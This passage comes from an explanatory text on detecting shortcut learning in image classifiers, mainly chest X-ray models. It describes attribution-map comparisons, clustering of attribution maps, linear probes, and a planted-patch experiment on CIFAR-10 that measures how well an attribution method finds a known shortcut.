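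Studies often do not include this kind of confirmation. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, for example, gradient maps highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The study describes these highlights as "possibly" showing reliance on shortcuts. A stronger claim would require a test that changes the image or the training data.

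### Recent searches for unknown shortcuts

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to make such searches rely less on someone noticing a strange map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) divides each image into regions and ranks them by attribution. It then compares the average rankings for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex. A corner is suspicious if it ranks high for the tested model and the attribute model but low for the balanced one. This comparison also gives some protection against artifacts, because a corner that the attribution rule highlights in every network would rank high for all three models.

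*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also clusters maps of where the evidence for a prediction lies, to show several recurring spatial patterns in one model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses linear probes instead of maps. These are simple classifiers trained on the outputs of a network's layers to find the depth at which a shortcut becomes detectable. As with the position information that padding provides, the network may not use what a probe detects.

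It is hard to measure how often these searches succeed on real data. SpRAy found the aeroplane strips, but nobody knows how many other shortcuts the same network had learned, so its success rate cannot be calculated. Planting a mark in the training images gives researchers a known shortcut to look for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces predictions back to regions of particular training images, added a patch to some CIFAR-10 training images so that networks would learn to associate it with dogs. It then measured what share of the highest-scoring 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. This share rose as more training images contained the patch, so a rare shortcut would be harder to find with this method than a common one.
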